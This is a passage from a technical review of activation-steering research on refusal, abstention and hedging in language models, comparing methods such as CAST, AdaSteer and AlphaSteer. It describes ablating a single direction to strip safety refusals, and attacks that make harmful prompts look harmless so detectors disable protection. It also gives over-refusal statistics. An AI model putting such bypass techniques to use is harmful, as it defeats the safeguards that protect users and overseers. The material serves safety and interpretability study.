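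*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes a partial exception. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the part of an activation along each direction by a coefficient between 0 and 1, instead of keeping or deleting it entirely. In a four-dimensional space, coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 add up to an effective rank of 1.5. The effective rank can therefore vary continuously, but only because the method grades the strength along each direction.

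### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

Wang and colleagues call the smallest rank that reliably controls a behaviour its steering dimensionality. Control has to work both ways, so they use two scores:

- S_add(k) is the share of answers to ordinary requests that become refusals, and remain coherent, when k directions are added.
- S_abl(k) is the share of answers to normally refused requests that stop being refusals, and remain coherent, when k directions are ablated.

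A behaviour has dimensionality t if neither score falls as k rises to t and neither improves much beyond t. Both scores must also be high at t, because an intervention that fails at every k also gives a flat curve. The coherence requirement prevents gibberish from counting as a successful removal of refusal.

The researchers compared two kinds of refusal. For refusals that result from safety training, they used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they paired refusing and helpful answers to the same 200 harmless requests. They tested ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For addition, they used 50 harmless requests and chose the best layer and strengths on separate data. For ablation, they used 50 requests in each of four settings:

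- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

Safety refusal turned out to be one-dimensional. On both Qwen and Llama, adding a single direction came close to the best score, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the models were instructed to refuse them. K-Means, SVD and PCA all worked for extracting the direction on Qwen, but only K-Means and SVD worked well on Llama. PCA may have failed there because it removes the shared shift.

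General refusal remained hard to control even at rank five. On Llama, adding K-Means directions beyond rank three brought little improvement, and ablation was ineffective in all four settings. On Qwen, ablation changed refusals but badly damaged coherence. Ablating three or five of the safety directions also made Qwen less coherent, so its score fell instead of levelling off.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. Another possible explanation for their results is where they measured activations. They measured safety activations at the end of the request, before the model answers, but general-refusal activations at the end of a complete answer. A direction measured after the model has refused may differ from the one that leads it to refuse. This can't be the whole explanation, because the safety directions, which came from requests, also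 did little to suppress general refusals.

Instructed refusal may also be mainly instruction-following. If the prompt contains an instruction to refuse everything, that instruction remains available to the model at every token, even if an intervention changes the model's assessment of harm. This could be useful in a product, because a company that tells its assistant to decline off-topic requests would probably want that rule to hold when a developer lowers the caution setting.

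The study covers only two fairly small models and one behaviour, and Wang and colleagues do not establish what causes the difference between the two kinds of refusal. It also does not test graded control, because the scores are based on yes-or-no labels and the researchers chose the addition strengths that worked best. A dimensionality of one therefore means that a single direction can reach both extremes, but it does not show whether that direction can reach the levels between them.

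### Many directions that each work alone

Wollschläger and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The basis vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other, and every direction in the cone should control refusal by itself. Negative values are excluded because they could push the model the other way. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂.

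The researchers trained the basis vectors by gradient descent, then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, but the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

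The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues count how many directions an intervention must use together, while Wollschläger and colleagues count how many perpendicular directions would each work alone. An intervention may need only one direction even when several would work. Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods gave distinct directions with similar effects, which supports this reading. Cheng and colleagues' finding that dissimilar refusal vectors act through mostly the same connections helps explain how distinct directions can have similar effects.

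The training method may exaggerate how alike the directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues used a difference-in-means vector to generate the refusals and harmful answers that served as training targets, so every new direction was trained to reproduce that vector's effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

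More directions can influence refusal than are needed to control it. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after further safety training. One dominant direction of change predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions at right angles to it corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and strengthened or weakened the dominant direction in later layers.

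### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Safety is one of several reasons for a model to withhold an answer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built a separate difference-in-means vector for each of three such reasons. They computed each vector from 64 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair share a template and differ only in the detail that makes one of them a request the model should not answer.

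| Reason to abstain | Request to decline or query | Request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Release date of the film *Casino Royale* | Release date of the 2006 film *Casino Royale* |
| Missing knowledge | Author of *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel | Author of *Pride and Prejudice* |
| Safety | Tutorial on picking a front-door lock | Tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

The main tests used Qwen 3 4B, a small reasoning model. Adding any of the three vectors in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting any of them made it abstain less. With the vectors rescaled to length one, a strength of 16 had the largest effect possible without much damage to the text. At 32, more than 10% of answers collapsed into repetition or similar failures. The unsteered model already declined every harmful request in the test, so the test could measure only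 a decrease in those refusals.

The most effective vectors were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarities were 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety, which correspond to angles of 79 to 85 degrees. Two random vectors in this space usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not accidental.

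Although the vectors overlapped little, each also changed a kind of abstention that another vector targeted. The vector for ambiguity changed abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge but not on harmful requests. The vectors for missing knowledge and for safety each changed all three kinds. In one example, the researchers asked who played a nonexistent character in a real film. The unsteered model replied that it could not recall the character and asked for clarification. After they subtracted the safety vector, it named an invented actress.

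*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in three models and their fine-tuned versions, much higher than Itai and colleagues' 0.19. Part of the gap arises because the higher figures are for the layer where the two directions agree most, whereas Itai and colleagues compared the layers where steering worked best.

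The choice of prompts may matter more. The study with the higher figures used only prompts that all six models refused, paired with similar ones that all six answered, so every difference vector includes the change from answering to refusing. Itai and colleagues also used requests that a model should decline but may not. For instance, Qwen confidently gave a wrong date when asked an ambiguous question about a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance. Their vectors may therefore represent the reason for abstaining more than the act of refusing, which would explain why the vectors differ so much. Neither study tests this.

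Both studies found an asymmetry. In the study with the higher similarities, a classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also recognised questions beyond the model's knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on those questions instead was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. The paper proposes that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify the reason.

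### What this means for a single caution setting

Refusal has several triggers, each with its own direction, that lead to a partly shared response. In one of Joad and colleagues' tests, ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but refusal rates for impossible or unclear requests were still roughly 30% to 50%.

A single caution setting based on the safety direction would thus affect more than harm-related refusals and still not cover every refusal. If a developer turned it down to stop a chemistry assistant from refusing harmless questions, the assistant might also make up more answers. Conversely, Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention of any kind may unintentionally weaken safety.

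Separate settings for harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge would describe their effects better than a single one. Hedging, for which Ji and colleagues found a linear feature, would probably need its own setting. Subtracting the ambiguity vector barely changed refusals of harmful requests, which shows that some separation is possible.

Settings can interfere with each other even if their directions are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and found that ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers, because the layers in between mix information from both. To get directions that barely affected each other, they had to add a penalty for this interference during training. A developer would therefore have to test every setting against every kind of refusal, even if the vectors were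 perpendicular.

### What extra directions add

An intervention can work on more requests when it uses more directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained several directions with the penalty for interference, then ablated them together on Gemma 2 2B. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose with each added direction and exceeded the share for the difference-in-means vector at four directions. Further directions brought diminishing gains. They also tried several directions from a cone on each prompt and kept the most effective one. With few attempts, this worked better than sampling repeatedly with a single direction, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts.

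Adding directions switches more requests from refusal to compliance, but it does not give finer control over how cautious an answer is. The experiments do not show more intermediate answers. Extra directions can also make a model less coherent, as they did with Qwen at ranks three and five.

Improving one direction can help more than adding another. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a single direction by gradient descent. On the over-refusal test XSTest, models refused more harmful requests with this direction than with the difference-in-means direction, at the same over-refusal rate. Itai and colleagues got stronger effects from vectors built with closely matched pairs than from those built with unrelated datasets.

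The strongest argument for using several directions comes from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because its causes seem to vary by task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. A single direction captured about 80% of the variation among refusal directions for harmful requests. The over-refusal directions differed between tasks, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

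The team compared ablating the general refusal direction with a method that adapts the steering to the task.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| General ablation | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Task-specific steering | 30 | 0 | 30 |

General ablation removed more justified refusals than mistaken ones and left the model refusing harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful requests. Task-specific steering eliminated the mistaken refusals but also more than halved the justified ones.

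The main dataset contains 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so it provides weak evidence about other tasks. Maskey and colleagues also found that activations vary along more dimensions during mistaken refusals than during justified ones. That count includes variation between tasks, so it does not show how many directions an intervention needs. The improvement in the table came from matching the steering to the task, and applying all the task directions to every request might not reproduce it.

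## Choosing the strength separately for each request

With a fixed steering strength, a request for a recipe gets the same push towards refusal as a request for bomb-making instructions. Several methods avoid this by setting the strength according to each request's activations. In tests by their developers, these methods usually increase the number of harmful requests that models resist, while leaving most ordinary requests alone. But they depend on measuring the activations, and that measurement can fail badly on unfamiliar input. In tests by two teams, models using one of the methods could solve almost no mathematics problems. Most of the methods also set the strength by how likely a request is to be harmful, rather than by how much harm an answer could do.

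### Signal, strength and vector

Maskey and colleagues got better results by matching the steering to the task. The methods below go further and adapt it to each request, by replacing the fixed α of plain addition with a function of the activation:

h ← h + f(s) · v

Here s is a signal, a number computed from the activation, and f converts the signal into a strength. The software works in three steps:

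1. Run the request through the model and compute s, for example from the position of the activation along some direction.
2. Convert s into a strength.
3. Add the vector at that strength while the model writes its answer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a theoretical reason to adapt α to the prompt, since the best strength depends on the context. The choice of f determines whether steering switches on and off or varies by degree. For example, if three requests have signals of 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9, a switch with a threshold of 0.5 and a strength of 10 applies strengths of 0, 10 and 10. A proportional rule with the same maximum applies 2, 5.5 and 9. A small change in wording that moves a signal from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the strength from 0 to 10 under the switch, but only from 4.9 to 5.1 under the proportional rule.

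### Thresholds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a switch known as CAST. It uses a refusal vector to change the model's behaviour and a separate condition vector, c, to detect harmful requests. To build c, the researchers paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions, averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, and took the first component of a principal component analysis. The signal is the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto c:

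s = cos(h, proj_c(h))

strength = α if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

At some layers the test is reversed, and steering applies when s is below θ. A search over layers, thresholds and both versions of the test picks the combination that best separates the training prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the rule was to steer when s at layer 7 was below 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, but the harmfulness threshold for another model, Zephyr, lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold chosen for one model means little for another. The software checks the condition once, on the prompt, and then steers either every token of the answer or none.

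Lee and colleagues tested seven models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered every request, the models refused 77% to 100% of harmful requests and 46% to 99% of harmless ones. When they steered only the requests that met the condition, the models refused 70% to 91% of harmful requests and 2% to 7% of harmless ones.

The test was favourable, with harmless requests that were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, drawn from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. The harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, and the harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench questions. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Canesse and colleagues found the 26-point rise in refusals described earlier, even though they searched for the best threshold in steps of 0.001.

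CAST has two adjustable numbers, α and θ. Raising α strengthens the steering on requests that meet the condition, and moving θ changes which requests meet it. Lee and colleagues point out that moving θ progressively loosens or tightens the model's guardrails, but they did not study this further. θ is close to the adjustable risk threshold that a developer would plausibly want, but two requests on the same side of it are treated the same, however different their signals.

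Condition vectors can also represent topics. Lee and colleagues built them for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice, and combined them into rules such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the test makes a model refuse everything except one topic, which would suit a health assistant. This worked best when the permitted topic differed clearly in meaning from the others. Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it removes refusals on a chosen topic, so a toxicology laboratory could lower caution only for questions about poisons. When the researchers removed refusals on some topics and added them on others, the added refusals tended to become less reliable.

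Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, also use a threshold, but theirs reverses the direction of steering. Their aim was to reduce over-refusal. For each request, the software appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and records how the activations change between the end of the request and the end of the addition. The signal is the similarity between this change and the average change for known harmful requests. If it is below the threshold, the software subtracts the refusal vector, and otherwise it adds it:

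strength = −α if s < T, and +α otherwise

Every request is therefore steered at full strength in one direction or the other, and the steering changes by 2α when a request crosses the threshold. This control is even less graded than CAST's, but it worked well in the paper's tests. Llama 2 7B's refusals fell from 58% to 9% on the safe questions in XSTest and from 100% to 94% on the unsafe ones. Across four models, refusals of the safe questions fell by an average of 25 percentage points. Summaries written by the steered models scored within about 1% of those written by the original models. The main tests did not include jailbreak prompts, which were the weak point when Goyal and Daumé reduced over-refusal.

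### Strengths that vary continuously

In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on jailbreaks. They took harmful requests that a model had answered, steered the model at various strengths on each one, and recorded the strength needed to make it refuse. That strength increased almost linearly with a request's distance from the refusing side. The measurements confirm that requests switch to refusal at different strengths, so the refusal rate across many requests can rise gradually even if the model either fully answers or fully refuses each one.

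AdaSteer computes two strengths from two positions:

λ_r = w_r · p_r + b_r

λ_c = w_c · p_c + b_c

The position p_r is measured along a rejection direction, which separates harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered. The position p_c is measured along a harmfulness direction, which separates harmless from harmful requests among those the model answered. λ_r sets the strength of a push towards refusal, and λ_c sets the strength of a push towards compliance. The paper calls the fitting procedure logistic regression, but the formulas are linear.

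The rejection direction is not enough by itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary instructions averaged −51 along it, further from refusal than one type of jailbreak at −26. A rule based only on this position would push ordinary instructions toward refusal at least as hard as that jailbreak. The compliance term corrects this, with a strength that averaged 0.22 to 0.32 on three sets of harmless requests and at most 0.10 on each of seven types of jailbreak. Without it, the share of safe questions that the model fully answered fell from 98% to 74%.

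The formula in the AdaSteer paper defines the compliance vector as the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction, so it lies on the same line as the rejection vector. AdaSteer therefore steers along one direction, with a strength that depends on two measurements. The harmfulness direction only improves the choice of strength.

Across three models, steering raised the average share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 30–41% to 86–92%. The share of safe questions fully answered rose from 94% to 98% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 86% to 93% on Gemma 2 9B, but fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On the general benchmark AlpacaEval, judges preferred the steered model's answers over the original's 48–50% of the time, where 50% means no change.

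Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, let a small neural network choose the strength. This controller takes the activations at the end of the request from the last third of the model's layers. It outputs an overall strength s and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer, and the shift at a layer is

s · w · α · v

where α is a setting that a developer can still adjust. The researchers trained the controller to output 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and penalised the squared error. Suppose that a fraction p of the training requests with certain activations are harmful. The average penalty for outputting s is then p(s − 1)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest at s = p. An output of 0.5 therefore means that the controller cannot tell whether a request is harmful. It does not mean that the request is half as harmful as one that scores 1.

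The team also varied α on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives the clearest dose-response curve for this kind of method. Figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons the steered model won.

| α | Toxic prompts refused | Jailbreak prompts refused | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 28 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 69 | 52 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 82 | 66 | 50 |
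| 2.0 | 93 | 79 | 50 |
| 3.0 | 95 | 81 | 45 |
| 4.0 | 95 | 82 | 42 |

Refusal rose steadily up to α = 2, with several usable levels and no visible loss of general quality. At that setting, the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 63% to 61%. This is good evidence that a developer can adjust by degrees how often a model refuses harmful prompts, but the yes-or-no labels don't show whether individual answers became more cautious. The main tests also left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is uncertain.

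All these methods choose one strength for the whole answer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, choose a new one for every token at every layer. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish unwanted from neutral text, and uses its output as a gate:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

h ← (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

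T can be any steering method. With plain addition at strength λ, T(h) is h + λv, and the second line simplifies to h ← h + g(h)λv. If θ · h + b is −4, 0 or 4, the gate g(h) is 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98, so setting λ = 2 adds 0.04, 1 or 1.96 times v to h. The gate keeps operating during the answer, so it can adjust the steering if harmless text turns harmful, which a single check on the prompt cannot do.

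The researchers demonstrated this by steering a model away from bananas, an inoffensive substitute for toxic content. When given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model drifted into computer code with plain addition but continued the story with the gate, even at twice the strength.

The main experiments measured toxic language, not refusal. The team allowed each method the same small losses in fluency and knowledge, then compared how much toxic output remained. On Qwen 2.5 7B, plain addition reduced toxic output from 29% to 14%, CAST to 11%, and addition with the gate to 10%. On Gemma 2 2B, plain addition reduced it from 19% to 5%, CAST to 14%, and addition with the gate to 3%.

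### A matrix that ignores harmless requests

*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the gate with a matrix Δ, which turns each activation into its own shift:

h ← h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should map harmless activations to zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector r. Let the columns of H_b be the harmless activations and the columns of H_m the harmful ones. The first condition, ΔH_b = 0, requires every row of Δ to be at right angles to every harmless activation. The directions with this property form a null space.

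Let P be the matrix that projects onto this null space, so that PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP then meets the harmless condition, because

ΔH_b = M(PH_b) = 0

whatever M is. This leaves M free to meet the harmful condition as well as possible, by minimising

‖MPH_m − R‖² + γ‖MP‖²

Every column of R is the refusal vector, and the γ term penalizes large entries. The problem is a ridge regression, so it can be solved exactly without iterative training.

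In a two-dimensional example, harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), harmful ones lie at (3, 2) and (4, 2), and the refusal vector r is (1, 4). The null space is the vertical axis, and the correct matrix turns an activation (x, y) into the shift y · (0.5, 2). This shift is zero for the harmless requests and exactly r for both harmful ones. A request at (3, 1) moves by (0.5, 2), half the refusal vector, so the strength grows with the distance from the horizontal axis.

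Now suppose a toxicologist's harmless question has an activation of (4, 2), the same as one of the harmful requests. No function of the activation can treat the two differently. If the null space has to exclude the toxicologist's question too, it contains only the zero vector, because (2, 0) and (4, 2) span the plane. The matrix is then zero and the method steers nothing. If the designers keep the vertical axis anyway, because most harmless requests have a small value there, the toxicologist gets the full refusal vector.

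The method can fail even without overlap. A threshold of 1.5 on the vertical axis separates harmless activations at (2, 0) and (2, 1) from a harmful one at (2, 2), but the two harmless points span the plane, so the matrix is zero again. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes the space harder to span, but they also vary at least slightly in almost every direction. In practice, P therefore has to keep the directions in which harmless activations are small, so the shift for harmless requests is only close to zero.

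In the toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, AlphaSteer did slightly better than plain addition on one model and slightly worse on two. They argue that AlphaSteer overfits when examples are scarce because its matrix has the square of the activation's length in entries, or about 2.4 million for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained their own gate on 64 sentences, so a test with so little data suits it better than AlphaSteer.

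### From refusal towards safe alternatives

All the methods so far change whether a model refuses or how much toxic text it writes. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to change what a refusal contains. They found that steered models often gave short stock refusals, and they wanted the models to explain the problem and offer a safe alternative.

At each layer, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and a refusal vector. It steers if the average over all layers is above zero. The researchers also built an alternative vector by having the model refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, once in a single short sentence and once with a reason and a safe alternative added. They took the difference between the average activations for the two versions and removed any overlap with the refusal vector.

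The two strengths change as the answer grows. At token i of at most T = 512,

λ_ref = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T))

On Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths start at 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for alternatives. They are 0.75 and 1.5 at token 128, and 0 and 2 at token 512. This steers the model to refuse first and then increasingly to offer help.

Across four sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of answers that offered an alternative from 25% to 75%, while refusal rates changed little. Most alternatives were safe, but the share containing harmful material rose from 9% to 18%. Unsafe alternatives therefore appeared in about 2% of all answers before steering and 13% after. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives in 90% of its answers, steering made almost no difference.

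This is the closest any of these methods comes to grading caution within an answer, since the wording changes while the refusal remains. It is less clear whether the change is gradual. With the starting refusal strength at 1.5, alternatives appeared in 33% of answers when the starting alternative strength was 0.5, 75% when it was 1.0 and 73% when it was 1.5. Nearly all of the change came between 0.5 and 1.0, and the researchers tested no strengths in that range. The score also measures only whether an alternative was present, not how helpful it was.

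### Comparing the methods

The reported results are hard to compare because each team tested its own method on different kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues used plain harmful requests and ordinary instructions, Cao and colleagues used harmless questions with alarming words, and Zhao and colleagues used jailbreaks. CAST's 83% refusal rate and AdaSteer's 92% defence rate therefore do not show which method is better.

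Zhao and colleagues ran CAST on their own jailbreaks, where it stopped 63%, 42% and 34% of attempts on the three models, far fewer than AdaSteer did. But they had adjusted AdaSteer on a small set of separate jailbreak prompts, while CAST was designed to detect plain harmful requests.

Kwon and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they tested several methods on the same two models and benchmarks. One of these, SafeSwitch, monitors a model's internal state and strengthens refusal when it detects danger. Figures are percentages.

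| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: safe XSTest questions answered | Llama 3.1 8B: school maths correct | Qwen 2.5 7B: safe XSTest questions answered | Qwen 2.5 7B: school maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 75 | 97 | 83 |
| CAST | 88 | 0.4 | 93 | 1 |
| AdaSteer | 94 | 72 | 90 | 7 |
| SafeSwitch | 79 | 74 | 74 | 82 |
| ALTSTEER | 94 | 74 | 95 | 83 |

The team had an interest in the outcome and chose its competitors' settings, but it was not alone in finding that CAST fails at mathematics. *AlphaSteer* reports 0% accuracy for CAST on two mathematics benchmarks with every model tested. But Hegazy and colleagues measured 75% for CAST on the same school mathematics benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, only two points below the unsteered model. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different layers and thresholds. Lee and colleagues themselves describe CAST as highly sensitive to these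 choices.

The table also shows that a narrow test can miss a serious fault. With AdaSteer, Qwen won 48% of AlpacaEval comparisons, which suggests almost no loss of quality, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 83% to 7%.

### Dependence on the detector

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they are only as good as their detectors, so that the problem of grading moves from the steering vector to a classifier. For refusal rates, a simple formula makes the point precise. Let q be the share of harmful requests that trigger steering, R(α) the refusal rate when every harmful request is steered, and R(0) the rate without steering. If triggering is unrelated to whether the model would have refused anyway, the overall refusal rate is

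q · R(α) + (1 − q) · R(0)

Raising α affects only the first term. For Hermes 2 Pro, Lee and colleagues report refusal rates of 19% without steering, 98% with constant steering and 83% with conditional steering, which implies that the detector caught about 81% of harmful requests. Raising α could not make up for the requests it missed. The same limit may explain why refusal of jailbreak prompts levelled off near 82% with Hegazy and colleagues' controller. If the controller outputs almost zero for a prompt, multiplying that output by a larger α changes little.

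False alarms also limit this method. In the mathematics tests with Llama 3.1 8B, *AlphaSteer* traced the failure to the detector, which placed most of the problems on the refusal side of the threshold. The form of the threshold test may contribute, because CAST's signal is close to zero for any activation that has little to do with the condition vector. If steering applies below the threshold, the model will refuse unfamiliar requests by default, even if they do not resemble harmful ones.

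As with refusals, most of a detector's alarms are false when harmful requests are rare enough. On Llama, 96% of the requests that triggered ALTSTEER's gate were harmful, and the gate caught 77% of all harmful requests. Together with the gate's overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 39% of the test requests were harmful and that the gate steered about 2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were harmful, the gate would steer about 27 harmless requests for each harmful request it steered, though some of the harmless ones might still get a useful answer.

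A detector also gives attackers another target. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a harmful prompt whose activations look harmless, and the controller would then turn off the protection. ALTSTEER's gate has a related weakness. It measures how strongly the model already tends to refuse, so a jailbreak that suppresses this tendency would probably keep the gate closed too.

The methods can still be useful despite this objection. Developers can measure a detector's errors on labelled requests without generating answers, and can set its threshold based on how common harmful requests are in their service. They can also check its calibration, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did for toxicity. If developers only want the model to refuse, though, an ordinary classifier followed by a stock refusal would achieve the same result. Steering has a clearer advantage when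 the answer itself should change, as in ALTSTEER.

A detector of harmful requests provides the wrong kind of signal for matching caution to the possible harm. The detectors in CAST, SCANS, DSAS and the controller method all learned from examples that were either harmful or not. If the steering strength depended on a detector's certainty that a request is harmful, an unmistakable insult could get stronger steering than an ambiguous question about growing a dangerous pathogen. AlphaSteer aims for the same refusal vector on every harmful request, and AdaSteer evens out differences between harmful requests by giving each one enough strength to make the model refuse. Developers would have to train the signal on graded ratings of severity.

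## Hedging and stated confidence

Steering can also change how much doubt a model expresses about its answers. Confidence often responds more gradually than refusal, and the goal is for a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. In one test, steering raised a model's average stated confidence from 18% to 86% in fairly even steps. In the chat versions of two models, however, most of the change occurred within a narrow range of steering strengths. Matching confidence to accuracy also requires a different strength for each question. Steering every answer towards more doubt improves calibration only up to a point, and sometimes the model doesn't answer at all.

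### Four measures of doubt

Suppose someone asks a model which famous piece of music comes from the opera *The Tsar Sultan*. The correct answer is "Flight of the Bumblebee". The model can express doubt in three ways, and a fourth measure shows whether the doubt is justified:

- Hedging is doubt in the wording, as in "It may be 'Flight of the Bumblebee'."
- Stated confidence is a number or label that the model gives on request, such as 60% or "almost certain".
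- Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know".
- Accuracy is how often the model is right when it answers the same question many times.

When Ji and colleagues sampled ten responses to this question from Llama 3.1, they got ten different meanings, only one of them correct. The spread of meanings is useful because software can measure it without knowing the right answer. It groups responses with the same meaning and computes the semantic entropy

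H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of responses in group k. Ten responses with ten meanings give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten responses with one meaning give 0.

Low entropy does not guarantee accuracy. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama consistently treated "a third" as 3 and answered 6, so the entropy was 0 although the correct answer is two-thirds. Entropy is also 0 when the model declines every time, as Llama did when asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding.

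Disclaimers about being an AI can make an answer sound reserved without expressing doubt about any fact. In *As a Language Model* (2026), Gemma 2 9B answered questions about itself without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. It produced disclaimers such as "As a large language model, I don't have feelings" in 52% of cases. Adding a difference-in-means vector for disclaimers raised this to 75%, about the same rate as with the template. If a judge model counted these disclaimers as hedging, its scores would combine two separate behaviours.

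### A direction for hedging

Ji and colleagues built their hedging vector from trivia questions. They asked each model to hedge whenever it was uncertain, and a judge model scored each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1, with hedging defined as one minus that score. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations at the end of questions that got heavily hedged answers and those that got plain ones. They rescaled it to length one.

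The team tested the vector on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three sets of questions. Adding the vector increased average hedging and subtracting it reduced hedging, with larger changes at greater steering strength. Qwen responded much less than the other two, which the researchers attribute to its longer activation vectors. A vector from one set also worked on the others.

The same judge model selected the examples and scored the results, so the vector might have captured some other property that the judge responds to. To check this, the researchers used a separate model to identify answers that resembled stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", and built a second vector from those answers. The second vector also increased hedging.

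The curve is hard to interpret because the judge gives "I don't know" the highest possible hedging score. The average can therefore rise because answers become more tentative or because the model gives fewer answers. The vector probably also mixes tentativeness with declining to answer. For the calibration experiments, the researchers contrasted questions that scored at least 0.9 for hedging with those that scored at most 0.05, and they note that unsteered models rarely hedge without declining.

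One example shows both effects. Ji and colleagues asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, and raised the strength:

| α | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Names the Harlem River |
| 0.14 | Expresses uncertainty, then names the Harlem River and adds that it is sometimes considered a strait |
| 0.70 | Expresses uncertainty, then names the Harlem River |
| 1.4 | Declines, because it cannot verify the name |

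Steering produced hedged answers, which fall between a plain answer and a refusal, as graded control requires. But the weakest steering already added the hedge, and steering five times as strong hardly changed how doubtful the wording was. The original answer was also correct, so steering only made it less useful.

### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

A fixed strength would make a model hedge facts it knows well. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength for each question by comparing two numbers. One is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum, written u_s, and the other is the hedging score of the answer, u_v:

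α = u_s − u_v, but never below 0 or above a cap

The rule applies when a detector based on the same two numbers flags an answer as probably false. The rule can only add hedging, so it does not help a model that hedges too much. For an entropy of 1.83 from ten samples, u_s is 1.83/2.30 ≈ 0.79, and an answer with almost no hedging (u_v = 0.05) would get a strength of 0.79 − 0.05 = 0.74. The caps on strength ranged from 0.4 for Mistral to 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Since the difference between the two numbers cannot exceed 1, a cap of 4.0 makes sense only if the software also rescales that difference, which the published formula does not show.

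The table shows results before and after steering, as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three question sets. A confident wrong answer, which the researchers call a confident hallucination, is one with little or no hedging.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
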